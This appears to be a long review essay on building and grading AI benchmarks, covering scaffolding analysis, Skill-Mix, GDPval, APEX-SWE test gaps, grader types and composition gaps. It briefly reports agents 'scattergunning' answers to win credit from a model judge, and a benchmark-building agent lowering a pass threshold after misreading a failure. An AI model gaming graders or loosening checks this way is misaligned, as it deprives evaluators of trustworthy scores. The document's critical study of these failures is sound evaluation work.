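The model under test then tries the original question and, if it fails, tries the versions in order of increasing help. The minimum scaffolding level, k, is the smallest number of revealed steps it needs to succeed. A model that needs no help has k = 0, and one that fails even with every step but the last revealed gets k = −1. In the egg example, the model fails the original, fails again when told that Janet uses seven eggs, and answers $18 when told that nine are left. Its k is 2, and An and colleagues conclude that it can multiply but cannot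 subtract and multiply in combination.

They applied the method to GSM8K, ToT Arithmetic (questions about dates and times) and Math-Hard (competition problems). The six models, from the Qwen, Llama and Granite families, had 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading systems. On whole problems, the models scored 78.4% to 93.6% for GSM8K, 18.2% to 46.1% for ToT Arithmetic, and 25.4% to 46.4% for Math-Hard.

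Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B both scored about 32% on ToT Arithmetic, but scaffolding revealed a difference between them. One kind of question gives two people's free hours and asks how many half-hour meetings would fit. Even when both models were given every step but the last, Qwen2.5-3B failed 15 of the 65 questions of this kind, while Granite-3.3-8B failed only 5. The overall scores would not give a developer this reason to treat the two models differently.

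An and colleagues ran a control to check that the revealed answers caused the gains. They took ToT Arithmetic problems that three of the models had solved only with scaffolding, and replaced the revealed values with placeholders. Accuracy dropped from 100%, which the selection guarantees, to between 7.6% and 14.4%, so rewording the question is not enough without the values. But the control is less informative than it looks, because rewriting can remove information needed to solve the problem. In the paper's own example, about a man renovating a house, the new version replaces the separate purchase and repair costs with their total. If a placeholder then replaced the total, nobody could solve the problem, so a low score would be unsurprising. The control also doesn't show why the values help. Each revealed answer shortens the problem, so even a model with no particular difficulty combining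 skills would improve somewhat.

An and colleagues describe the level k as marking the earliest point at which reasoning fails, but if the model either can or cannot do each step, k marks the last step it can't do. Suppose a model reads receipts and adds them up perfectly but always misapplies the €60 cap on dinner. It still fails when given the amounts and the total, and succeeds only when it also has the result of the policy check. So k is 3, and the method lists reading and adding as part of the bottleneck. An evaluator could avoid this by revealing each step's result separately. An and colleagues reveal the results cumulatively to capture how errors spread, and accept that this makes it harder to trace a failure to a single skill.

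The size of k also depends on how the teacher divides the problem. In the appendix to the same paper, the egg problem has five steps instead of three, since subtracting the breakfast eggs and subtracting the muffin eggs count separately. The model that needed two revealed steps would now need three. When An and colleagues repeated the date and time analysis with Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher, an average of 3.7 of each model's five most common bottlenecks stayed the same. That is reasonable agreement for a method that depends on how a language model solves each problem. Verification also left an easier set of problems. It removed 551 of 1,324 Math-Hard problems, and Granite-3.3-8B scored 46.4% on the rest, compared with 36.6% on the full set.

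The approach works best where every step has a definite answer. In the expense report, an evaluator could reveal the receipt amounts, the total and the result of the policy check, and learn which of them the model had got wrong. An and colleagues say it is much less suited to open-ended writing, which includes the note to the manager.

### Sub-questions cut from their context

An and colleagues also tested each step separately, as a narrow suite does. On the GSM8K skill of extracting quantities from the story, the six models scored between 0.11 and 0.29, far below their scores on most other skills. Yet the same models solved 78% to 94% of the whole problems, which require this skill. To work out Janet's earnings, for example, a model has to find how many eggs the ducks lay.

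The detailed results sharpen the contradiction. Ten GSM8K problems share one sequence of skills that begins with extraction. Five of the six models solved all ten without help, and the sixth solved nine. Revealing just the extracted quantities corrected only 10 to 22 wrong answers per model, out of nearly 1,200 problems. The mismatch isn't limited to extraction. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 74% over the 15 most common GSM8K skills in isolation. With about four steps per problem, the product rule would predict about 30% on whole problems, but the model scored 80%. On GSM8K, the isolated scores understate what models can do in combination, although An and colleagues conclude that isolated tests overstate it.

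The most likely explanation is that the isolated questions were poor tests. The first step of the egg problem in the appendix reads "Determine the total number of eggs produced each day", and the paper labels it as extraction. The answer is 16 if the model sees the problem's story, but the question can't be answered without it. An and colleagues do not say whether the models saw the story, and they print no prompt for this test. Missing context alone would not explain all the results, because the models did well on other steps that also depend on earlier numbers, such as multiplying the eggs sold by $2. Perhaps the models received the answers to earlier steps, which would leave only the first step without the information it needs.

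Other explanations are possible. A model that did receive the story might have gone on to answer the original question, giving $18 when the grader expected 16. The grader, another language model instructed to take units into account, might have rejected "16" when the reference answer was "16 eggs". Or the models might have memorised whole GSM8K problems, which have been public since 2021, and reached the right total without doing the steps. Of these explanations, only memorisation would leave the extraction score valid as a measure of extraction, and the paper does not test for memorisation.

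Clean inputs make an isolated step easier than it was in the whole task, but a step can also become harder or impossible if the evaluator leaves out something the whole task provided. A model can't answer "How far is the dinner over the limit?" without both the receipt and the policy. "Give the total" is ambiguous without the expense form, which would show whether the employer wants the amount before or after applying the cap.

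An isolated question can still be a sound test, but someone has to check that it is answerable as the model sees it. The verification stage in *STaD* covers the rewritten whole problems, so it would not catch an isolated step that lacks the facts needed to answer it. Guan and colleagues had a person complete every ComponentBench task twice before including it, and corrected those found to be broken. Having a few people answer a sample of the extraction questions, with exactly the text the models received, would probably have shown within an hour whether the 0.11 result reflected the model's ability or a flaw in the question.

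## How composite tasks are built and graded

A composite task can go wrong at more points than a narrow one. Its builder has to choose the work or skills it represents, write or collect the items, decide which materials and tools the model gets, define what the model must submit, and build a grader. The builder should then test the benchmark, because a mistake at any step changes what a score means and can't be detected from the score alone.

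### Items drawn from a list of skills

Yu and colleagues introduced Skill-Mix in 2023, and *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The evaluator randomly draws a topic and k skills from a list of 101 language skills, which range from literary and rhetorical devices to logic and common sense. The model is then asked for a short text on that topic that shows every skill drawn. With k = 3, the request might be for two sentences about gardening that contain a metaphor, a faulty argument and a hint of what somebody else believes. The text can have at most k − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence has to show at least two skills. If k is 1, the limit is one sentence. Another model grades the text, giving one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit, for a maximum of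 k + 3.

An evaluator can draw N! / (k!(N − k)!) different sets of k skills from a list of N. For 100 skills taken five at a time, this is (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), or 75,287,520. The table gives the share of all possible sets that a model's training data could cover if it contained a million texts, each showing a different set of skills.

| Skills per text (k) | Possible sets from 100 skills | Share covered by a million texts |
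|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | All |
| 3 | 161,700 | All |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 26% |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 1.3% |

With five skills, a random draw would nearly always be a combination absent from the model's training data, so the model could not simply reproduce a suitable text from that data. This argument does not hold for two or three skills. Even with five, the large number of combinations makes it look stronger than it is, because any five-skill text contains ten pairs of skills, and there are only 4,950 pairs to learn.

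Drawing skills at random takes little effort, and the builder can make the items harder by raising k, the number of skills combined. But the combinations are arbitrary and may not resemble real work. An item might ask for two sentences about gardening that contain a faulty argument, for example. A Skill-Mix score is therefore evidence about combining skills, but only weak evidence about any particular job. Like Skill-Mix, CrossEval starts from a list of capabilities.

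Zhao and colleagues asked whether training could improve this ability. They trained two small open models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on 13,957 texts that GPT-4 had written. Each text showed one, two or three skills and had earned full marks. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical devices. The main test used the remaining skills, such as logic and common sense, which the models had seen in single-skill texts but never in combination. The table gives the share of LLaMA's texts that earned full marks on these held-out skills.

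| Skills per text (k) | Before training | Trained on single-skill texts | Trained on one to three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 87% | 96% |
| 2 | 28% | 43% | 78% |
| 3 | 4% | 5% | 37% |
| 4 | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Training LLaMA on one skill at a time nearly doubled its success with single skills but hardly changed its success with three. Training on combinations raised its three-skill success rate from 4% to 37%, and Mistral's from 8% to 49%. Zhao and colleagues also stress the gains with four and five skills, but these were small. The training texts never combined that many skills. The results held up when Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 as the grader, so GPT-4 was not merely favouring texts in its own style.

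Training on combinations helps, but part of the gain may come from learning the format. Training texts with two skills had to fit both into one sentence, and the test rewards the same compression. It is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary writing. Because this training helps, a developer can also train for this kind of benchmark without seeing its items.

### Items collected from professionals

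Other builders start from jobs. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then looked within each for the occupations with the highest total pay whose work is mostly digital. An occupation qualified as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. GPT-4o labeled the tasks, which came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

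GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, basing them on work they had done. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. At least three people reviewed each task, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

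*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) collects larger projects, many of which took their contributors days or weeks. It has 1,490 task instances in 55 fields, from machining to brain imaging, and more than 250 experts helped develop it. An expert uploads a finished project and specifies the request, input files, software, deliverable and scoring method. Reviewers screen the proposal, engineers turn it into a runnable task and try it out, and a committee of experts checks the reference answer and the scoring limits. When the paper appeared, 323 instances were still waiting for that last check. Only 150 instances were public. The rest stay private so that developers can't train on them, and some will replace public tasks over time.

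Sun and colleagues accept a task only if it matches real practice, takes an expert substantial time and has a result that can be checked. They reject "Apply a color filter in DaVinci" (a video editor) because it is a single edit, but accept moving a running cheetah into footage of a race, which requires tracking, cutting out, compositing and colour matching.

The requirement for a checkable result rules out designing a role-playing game with monsters, because there is no target to compare it with. It favors reproducing an existing game, because code can compare the copy's maps and characters with the original. Reproducing a game is a substantial job, but it leaves out the decisions that make game design difficult. A benchmark that requires checkable answers will contain too much work with a known answer, even when every task comes from a professional.

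*APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark for banking, consulting and legal work, uses a third method. Professionals first carried out simulated projects from scratch, producing the files a real project would. They then wrote 480 tasks using the files from 33 of these projects, called "worlds". An agent therefore has to find the relevant documents among unrelated ones, which it wouldn't have to do if the request came with a few attached files.

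### Occupations that benchmarks leave out

GDPval and *Agents' Last Exam* both exclude physical work. GDPval's 5% threshold also excludes sectors such as agriculture and utilities, even if some of their jobs are digital. Patwardhan and colleagues also exclude tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. GDPval includes social workers, for example, but none of their tasks involve talking to a client.

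Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to screen 1,016 O*NET entries and kept 117 of the 867 occupation codes in the federal classification. They grouped these into 51 fields and added four for newer kinds of digital work. They then used a language model to help map earlier benchmarks onto the 55 fields. Sixteen major benchmarks together had no tasks in 13 of them.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Fields covered, out of 55 |
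|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 26 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Exam questions | 20 |
| GDPval | Professional deliverables | 16 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 14 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line tasks | 6 |
| SWE-bench | Software repairs | 5 |
| WebArena | Website tasks | 4 |

These counts overstate coverage. MMLU leads the table because its questions span many subjects, but answering a multiple-choice question about law isn't legal work. A field also counts as covered even if it has only one task. The current public version of *Agents' Last Exam* covers all 55 fields with 122 tasks, but 57 of these are in business, computing and health. Law and education have two each, which is too few to judge how well a model does the work of either field.

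Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval and *Agents' Last Exam* are wrong to select domains by share of GDP or from O*NET. They say AI's effects are uneven and the strongest models aren't worth their price for many tasks, so a benchmark that tracks those models should focus on where they will matter most. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity and biology, and deliberately omits government and real estate.

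That is a reasonable choice for investors and anyone following the most advanced models, but it would be a poor one for a labour ministry that wants to know which jobs are likely to change. It also relies on a forecast of where AI will be valuable, and the benchmark can't show that the forecast was wrong about a sector it leaves out.

### The setting and the product

Two benchmarks can use the same kind of work and still measure different things, because one supplies the right documents and the other makes the model find them, or because one grades a finished report and the other only a number in it. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose that builders publish a one-page record with four fields. They derive three of them from research on how professions divide up work, how people depend on the materials at hand, and how work passes from one group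 to another. The fourth comes from the theory of test validity. (The Agentic Benchmark Checklist asks related questions about agent tasks and their graders.)

The table shows the record for the expense report and for a task from APEX-SWE, a set of software engineering tasks from the company Mercor. The APEX-SWE task is to write a script that uploads a list of users to cloud storage.

| Field | Question | Upload task | Expense report |
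|---|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | Which work does the task stand for? | Following a procedure and keeping records | Keeping records and checking them against a policy |
| Tested setting | What does the model get, and where does its part begin and end? | The user list, login details and a simulated storage service. Begins with a written request and ends before deployment | Five photographs, the policy and a blank form. Begins after the trip and ends before approval |
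| Required work product | What must the model leave for the next person or system? | A working script, and a stored file whose rows match the user list | A completed form and a note to the manager |
| Evaluated result | What does the grader check? | That the script runs and puts a non-empty file of the right format in the right place | Undecided until the builder writes a grader |

The most useful step is to compare the last two fields. In the upload task, the product includes rows that match the user list, but no test compares the two. Hua and colleagues call this an evaluation gap, because uploading that list is part of the request. An unchecked requirement counts as a gap if it appears in the task materials or the benchmark's own claims. If it comes only from an analyst's knowledge of how such work is usually done, it marks a scope boundary, and the score is sound but doesn't support claims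 beyond that point.

One GDPval task, for instance, is to create a tool that assesses the risk of applicants for federal grants. In a real agency, somebody would also sign off the tool and archive it, but these steps are outside the task's scope because the request doesn't include them. The request does require the tool to work for all types of applicant, and the published scoring rubric has a gap because it has no criterion for this.

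OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents, is meant to test reasoning grounded in those documents, but it grades only the final number. A model could get full marks for a number it remembered from training.

To see how common the problem was, Hua and colleagues read the test code for all 25 public Integration tasks in APEX-SWE, which involve connecting cloud and business services. In 12 tasks, the tests checked everything in the main output that should come from the source data. They checked some of it in 10 tasks and none of it in 3. In 13 of the 25 tasks, therefore, an output with altered data could pass every test.

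Hua and colleagues confirmed this in two tasks by running incorrect scripts. For the upload task, they wrote one script that uploaded five made-up users, one that uploaded only the first row and one that scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests, as did the correct solution. When a single check against the user list was added, only the correct solution passed. In the second task, archiving support tickets, a script that never accessed the ticketing system and uploaded a table with only column headings passed all 14 tests.

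Of the 13 tasks with gaps in their checks, 11 produced many records, whereas 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks produced a single record or value. When the output is a table rather than one ticket number, it is easy to forget to test its contents.

The other 11 cases rest on reading the code. Two authors who read it independently agreed on 21 of the 25 tasks. A third later matched the settled labels on all 25, but the team had clarified its definitions using the same tasks, so that agreement is weaker evidence. The audit shows that the APEX-SWE score couldn't have revealed a model passing by uploading wrong data, but it doesn't show that any model did.

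### What different graders reward

*ShellBench* (2026) summarises how seven benchmarks of professional work grade their tasks. The grading methods differ a great deal, and each kind of grader rewards some qualities and misses others.

| Grader | Rewards | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| End-state test | Leaving files or databases in the required state | Anything that nobody wrote a test for |
| Weighted rubric | Meeting the listed criteria | Faults that the list leaves out |
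| Blind expert comparison | Overall quality, including presentation | Whether the preferred work is good enough to use |
| Model judge | Output that appears to meet a criterion | Errors that are hard to see in the output, and attempts to game the criteria |
| Milestone credit | Progress through the task | Whether the result is usable |

An end-state test checks what the agent has left behind, as in Anthropic's flight-booking example. AutomationBench uses such tests for 600 business workflows in 47 simulated apps seeded with misleading records and company rules. These tests miss whatever their writers didn't think to check, as the APEX-SWE audit shows.

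Rubrics can be very long. MKA, another of the seven, has 200 professional tasks and 14,284 pass-or-fail criteria weighted by experts, about 71 per task. Rubrics this long are less likely to omit something, but a model usually has to apply them.

Model judges make errors too. *APEX-Agents* uses one to apply its rubrics, and Mercor (2026) had to retune it because it gave credit for "scattergunning", in which an agent offers several answers in the hope that one meets the criterion. Mercor's researchers labelled 1,407 rubric items by hand to retune the judge. On the 354 they set aside for testing, the new judge detected scattergunning much more often, but the share of criteria it wrongly marked as failed rose from 5.3% to 8.0%. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page, the best model on *APEX-Agents*, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores 75.5%, with a margin of 4.7 points either way. That margin is larger than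 the shift in the judge's error rate, but it reflects only sampling error, and a shift in the judge's error rate moves every model's score in the same direction.

Sun and colleagues limit this risk by using a judge only for outputs that code can't grade, such as a video clip. The judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions, and code adds up the answers. They also reject any task whose only proposed test is to ask a model whether the result looks right.

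GDPval is graded mainly by experts from the relevant occupation, who rank two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them from a human professional. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work wins or ties. Experts can judge qualities that are hard to put in a rubric, but each comparison takes them more than an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of the 220 public tasks, or 1,980 per model, which took roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. An automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time. OpenAI offers it as a cheaper alternative, but not as a full substitute.

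The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and Claude's deliverables often used the first person. Presentation also counted for a lot. In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6% wins or ties and stood out for formatting and layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to render its files as images and check how they looked, among other instructions, its win rate rose by five points. Whether rewarding presentation is a flaw depends on the job. A client cares whether a slide deck is readable, though probably less than whether its figures are right.

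Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists GPT-5.5 at 84.9% wins or ties, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no GDPval result when it announced the newer GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the deliverables behind a score of 84.9% may not be fit to use, because an expert may prefer the better of two poor reports and a tie counts in the model's favour. Grading against an absolute standard can give a very different impression. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. The two results don't conflict, because Hong's tasks and models differ from those in OpenAI's evaluation and the two methods measure different things.

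Milestones allow partial credit for an almost finished job, which a pass-or-fail grader would score the same as one that never started. TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company, gives weighted credit for checkpoints within each of its 175 tasks. *Agents' Last Exam* reports both the share of tasks with full marks (the pass rate) and the average score with partial credit. The table shows results on its 122 public tasks from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard in late November 2026.

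| Model | Pass rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, run in Codex | 29.5% | 58.9% |

Gemini 4 Carbon passed four more tasks than GPT-6 Astra, which is too small a difference to rank them with much confidence. In the last two rows, GPT-5.6 Sol passed one more task than MiniMax M3.1 Flash but scored more than 10 points lower on average. Someone who plans to finish the model's work by hand might therefore prefer MiniMax, but the higher average is no reason to choose it for someone who wants to use the output as it is.

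Partial credit can also hide a fatal mistake among many small successes. To prevent this, most tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* have a gate, a check that the work must pass before the grader measures its quality. For instructions that guide a cutting machine, the grader first checks that the tool never collides with anything. If it collides, the score is zero, however accurate the rest of the part would have been.

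Changing the tasks also changes the scores. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard for the first version, which had 147 public tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra had 34.2%. Both scored higher on version 1.1, GPT-6 Astra by more than eight points, so anyone comparing scores across versions would mistake easier tasks for better models.

### The expense report as a finished item

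The expense report needs more detail before anyone could use it as a test. For instance, the request has to specify that the total on the form is the amount spent before applying the €60 cap on dinner, so that €508.30 is the only right answer. The builder also has to decide whether the model may open a spreadsheet. Suppose it may, and the grader uses a gate and a rubric. To pass the gate, the form must open and list exactly five expenses. The rubric then gives up to 100 points.

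Two imperfect submissions show how the grading works. In the first, the model misreads the taxi fare as €28.50 instead of €23.50, so both the form and the note give a total of €513.30, but the note warns about the dinner. In the second, the form is perfect and the note gives the right total but doesn't mention the dinner.

| Criterion | Checked by | Points | Misread fare | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
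| Each amount matches its receipt (6 points each) | Code | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| The form's total is €508.30 | Code | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The note gives the total as €508.30 | Code | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The note says that dinner was €11.80 over the cap | Model judge | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| The note's other statements agree with the receipts and policy | Model judge | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Score | | 100 | 64 | 75 |

The submission with the single misread digit loses 36 points because the error affects three criteria. A builder who finds this too harsh could give credit for a total that correctly adds up the amounts on the form, but that would reward a wrong claim. The pass mark matters as much as the weights. Both submissions pass if the mark is 60, only the one without the warning passes if it is 70, and both fail if a pass requires full marks. The employer might well think the missing warning is the worse error,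 since the manager could approve the overspend without knowing about it. In that case the warning should be a gate. The accounts department is better placed to make that decision than an AI evaluator.

Simpler graders would give different results. A test that only compares the form's total with the sum of its amounts would pass the form with the misread fare, because the wrong amounts do add up to €513.30. The test for one APEX-SWE task has this flaw, because it compares a report's figures only with each other and not with the source data. A test that only checks for €508.30 would pass the submission that lacks a warning. It would also pass a form that lists the hotel at €310.00 and the train at €88.40, because those two errors cancel out.

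One set of receipts makes one item, and a benchmark needs many. *Agents' Last Exam* gets several instances from one workflow by changing the input and reference files while keeping the grader. The builder could similarly vary the amounts, currencies and number of receipts. Some trips should have no expense over the cap, because otherwise a model could earn the 25 points by always reporting that dinner was over the cap.

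### Checking the benchmark itself

Benchmark builders usually check tasks by human review. GDPval's reviewers and the committee for *Agents' Last Exam* read tasks before release to find ambiguous requests and wrong reference answers. A builder can also run a benchmark on models whose relative strength is known, and then on deliberately broken versions of those models to see whether the checks catch them.

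Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benchmark Factory* a system built at Meta, where teams wanted to test coding agents on the company's own software. An AI agent collects past code changes and turns each into a task. The model under test gets a description of the change and has to write it, and GPT-5.5 scores its work from 0 to 100 against the change that Meta's engineers made. Scores above a set threshold count as a pass. The agent runs models from a strong, a middle and a weak tier on the tasks and accepts the benchmark only if the results meet conditions called anchors. Each model must beat every model in a lower tier by at least five percentage points, and every pass rate must lie between 10% and 85%, since a test that every model passes or fails can't distinguish between them.

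If the benchmark fails, the agent tries to repair it. The risk is that an agent that can change anything will eventually find a version that ranks the models as expected, so Shahidi and colleagues set the order of repairs. The agent first changes which tasks it collects and adjusts the pass threshold last. It can't alter the grader or the expected ranking.

They adopted these rules after a mistake. One model scored 0% because someone had entered its name incorrectly. The agent attributed the score to poor ability and lowered the pass threshold from 80 to 60. Shahidi and colleagues later had to retract their acceptance of the benchmark.

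The deliberately broken versions show what the anchors can catch.

| Version | Fault | Pass rates across the models | Anchor that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial tasks | Changes of at most five lines in one file | 91–95% | Range and ranking |
| Shuffled references | Grader compares work with the wrong solution | 0% | Range and ranking |
| Self-report | Grader reads the agent's account of its work but never the code | 90–96% | Range |
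| No reference | Grader sees the work and the task description only | 90–100% | Range |
| Length only | Grader scores the length of the code | 54–65% | Ranking |
| Lenient threshold | 10 points out of 100 is a pass | 98–100% | Range |

Shahidi and colleagues also shuffled results between models to remove any true ranking. In simulations, these shuffled benchmarks met the anchors within five attempts at most 1.4% of the time.

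The intact grader also failed when rerun on 52 new tasks alongside the broken graders. It put all the models in the right order by average score, but two of the five gaps in pass rate were under the required five points. The intact grader passed, and all five broken graders still failed, under a more lenient rule fixed before the work was rescored. A five-point margin is hard to meet with so few tasks, so a rejection may only mean that the sample is too small. The test could also accept a bad grader. The self-report grader would have met the anchors if the threshold had been exactly 94, leaving only the rule about repairs and a human check to reject it.

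Accepted benchmarks also gave the expected rankings for two models and two reasoning settings that were not used to build them. In results pooled across five groups of developers, GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of tasks and the older GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed more at high reasoning effort than at low. GPT-5.5 was the grader, so it might have favoured its own work in the first comparison but not in the second.

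Three engineers also reviewed 30 tasks. They rated 40 of 58 verdicts correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts failed work for lacking details that the task description never mentioned. The anchors can't reveal that fault if it lowers every model's score about equally.

They would probably miss the APEX-SWE gap for a similar reason. Stronger models write working scripts more often, so a test that never reads the uploaded rows can still rank the models correctly and give pass rates in the right range. A few wrong answers written by hand would have exposed the gap, as Hua and colleagues' three bad scripts did. For the expense report, a builder could submit a blank form, another employee's correct claim, and the form whose hotel and train errors cancel out. If any of them passes, the grader needs another check.

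## Whether models that have each skill can combine them

Even with a sound grader, testing a model on a whole job doesn't show why it failed. The two sides disagree about how often a model has all the skills a job needs and still can't combine them.

### Defining the gap

Ofir Press and colleagues named this the "compositionality gap" in 2022, after testing GPT-3 models on questions that need two facts. To give the birth year of a book's author, for instance, a model has to know who wrote the book and when that person was born. The composition gap is the share of wholes that a model gets wrong among those whose parts it gets right:

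(items with every part right and the whole wrong) / (items with every part right)

Suppose a model works on 100 expense claims and passes the separate recognition, calculation and summarisation tests for 60 of them. If it fails the complete report for 15 of those 60, the gap is 25%. The other 40 claims don't count towards the gap.

A drop in the average score is different from a composition gap. If a model reads the receipts correctly for 90% of claims and adds the amounts correctly for 90%, and the errors are independent, it gets both right for 81%. That is nine points below its score on either skill, but the composition gap is zero because every failed claim contains an error in reading or adding.

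Later studies also measure this gap, but in different ways, so a 40% gap in one is not the same finding as a 40% gap in another. *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares average scores on different sets of prompts. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* counts a problem only if the model fails it even with the intermediate answers, and divides by all problems, including those whose parts the model can't do. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about the parts, requiring a model to show that it knows each fact reliably.

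### Prompts that need two capabilities

CrossEval, the benchmark in *Law of the Weakest Link*, covers seven capabilities: English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use and long documents. It also covers seven pairs of them, such as coding with reasoning or Spanish with image recognition. It has 1,400 prompts written or translated by people, 100 for each of the 14 categories. In one paired prompt, the model has to find which way Tokyo's rainfall has been trending over ten years, which requires searching the web and then reasoning about the figures. A language model grades the answers from 1 to 5, using example answers rated by experts.

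Zhong and colleagues obtained 58 scores on paired capabilities across 17 models. Of these, 38 were lower than the model's scores on both single capabilities, and the other 20 fell between the two, closer to the lower one. They call this the law of the weakest link.

The 20 scores in between are not evidence of a composition gap, because a model that codes well and reasons badly will do badly on tasks that need both, even if it has no trouble combining them. Zhong and colleagues also used system prompts to strengthen particular capabilities, and found that strengthening the weaker capability in a pair raised the paired score much more than strengthening the stronger one. That supports the weakest-link pattern, which is mainly a finding about the individual skills.

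The 38 scores below both parts are more interesting, but the paired prompts may be harder. Annotators aimed for 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard prompts in every category, but each category had its own criteria for those labels, so a hard prompt in coding with reasoning may differ in difficulty from a hard prompt in coding. The number 58 also makes the evidence look broader than it is, because all the models faced the same seven sets of paired prompts. If the annotators happened to write a difficult set for tool use with reasoning, every model tested on it would score low.

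The Spanish pairs offer a better comparison. Zhong and colleagues made them by translating English prompts, so the set that combines Spanish with reasoning contains the same problems as the set for reasoning alone. A lower score on the Spanish set can't come from harder problems, though it could come from clumsy translation. The count of 38 includes these pairs along with the others.

### The same recordings, alone and combined

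*When Capabilities Fail to Compose* avoids the problem of unmatched prompts by using the same recordings throughout. Each recording has two spoken questions. In the combined task, the model answers only the question that matches a cue, such as the speaker's gender or emotion. In one separate test it answers both questions, and in another it only says which segment matches the cue.

Four open audio models did worse on the combined task than on plain question answering in 39 of 40 settings, by 26.7 percentage points on average. But the combined task also requires picking the right segment, and a model that picks the wrong one will answer the wrong question. A fair baseline therefore multiplies the scores on the two parts. The table gives this baseline for two of the models on mathematics questions.

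| Model | Cue | Answers the questions | Picks the right segment | Product | Combined task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Gender | 82.4% | 76.7% | 63.2% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Emotion | 82.4% | 72.7% | 59.9% | 40.2% |
| MiniCPM-o | Gender | 88.7% | 94.8% | 84.1% | 93.3% |
| MiniCPM-o | Emotion | 88.7% | 68.3% | 60.6% | 55.3% |

Qwen2.5-Omni falls 15 to 20 points short of the product, so it seems to perform worse when it has to combine the steps. MiniCPM-o falls about five points short when the cue is emotion and exceeds the product when the cue is gender. Most of MiniCPM-o's apparent trouble with combining skills comes from trouble picking the segment, which a separate test of that skill would have shown.

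The grader matters as much as the baseline. MiniCPM-o scored 93.3% with a grader that used a language model to find the intended answer in the output. The same outputs scored 26.3% with a stricter grader, which accepted only answers inside the required tags. This is the only one of the 40 settings in which the combined score was higher, but the stricter grader would have made it one of the largest drops in the study.

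### Handing the model the steps and the answers

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* uses a method called OracleLadder, which gives a model the same problem with different amounts of help. It resembles the scaffolding in *STaD*, but it also controls for the wording of the help and tests each step separately with a self-contained question. A strong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads a mathematics problem and its solution and writes a roadmap of intermediate goals with their answers. The tested model then attempts the problem eight times under each of three conditions: with no help, with the roadmap, and with the roadmap plus all the intermediate answers. Code checks whether each final answer is mathematically equivalent to the reference answer.

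The problems come from NuminaMath, a public collection. GPT-5.4 Thinking produced valid roadmaps for 1,024 of 2,000 problems. Of these, the researchers kept the 354 that had at least two steps to test and that a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed in all eight attempts even though it solved each step at least once. They tested six models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on these problems. Two were versions of Qwen3-8B-Base that the researchers had trained further, MilestoneRL-2K with rewards for correct steps and OutcomeRL-2K with rewards for final answers only.

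The controls test whether a model benefits from the content of the roadmap or just from being told to work in steps. These are the results for MilestoneRL-2K.

| Help given | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Roadmap from a different problem | 78 |
| General advice to break the problem into steps | 96 |
| Correct roadmap | 123 |
| Correct roadmap with wrong answers | 119 |
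| Correct roadmap with correct answers | 140 |

Only help that matched the problem made a difference, and a roadmap of the steps helped more than the answers to them. The same happened on recent problems from AIME, an American math competition. Another small model solved 17 of the 38 problems it had failed in the screening when given the correct roadmap, and 5 when given either a wrong or a generic one.

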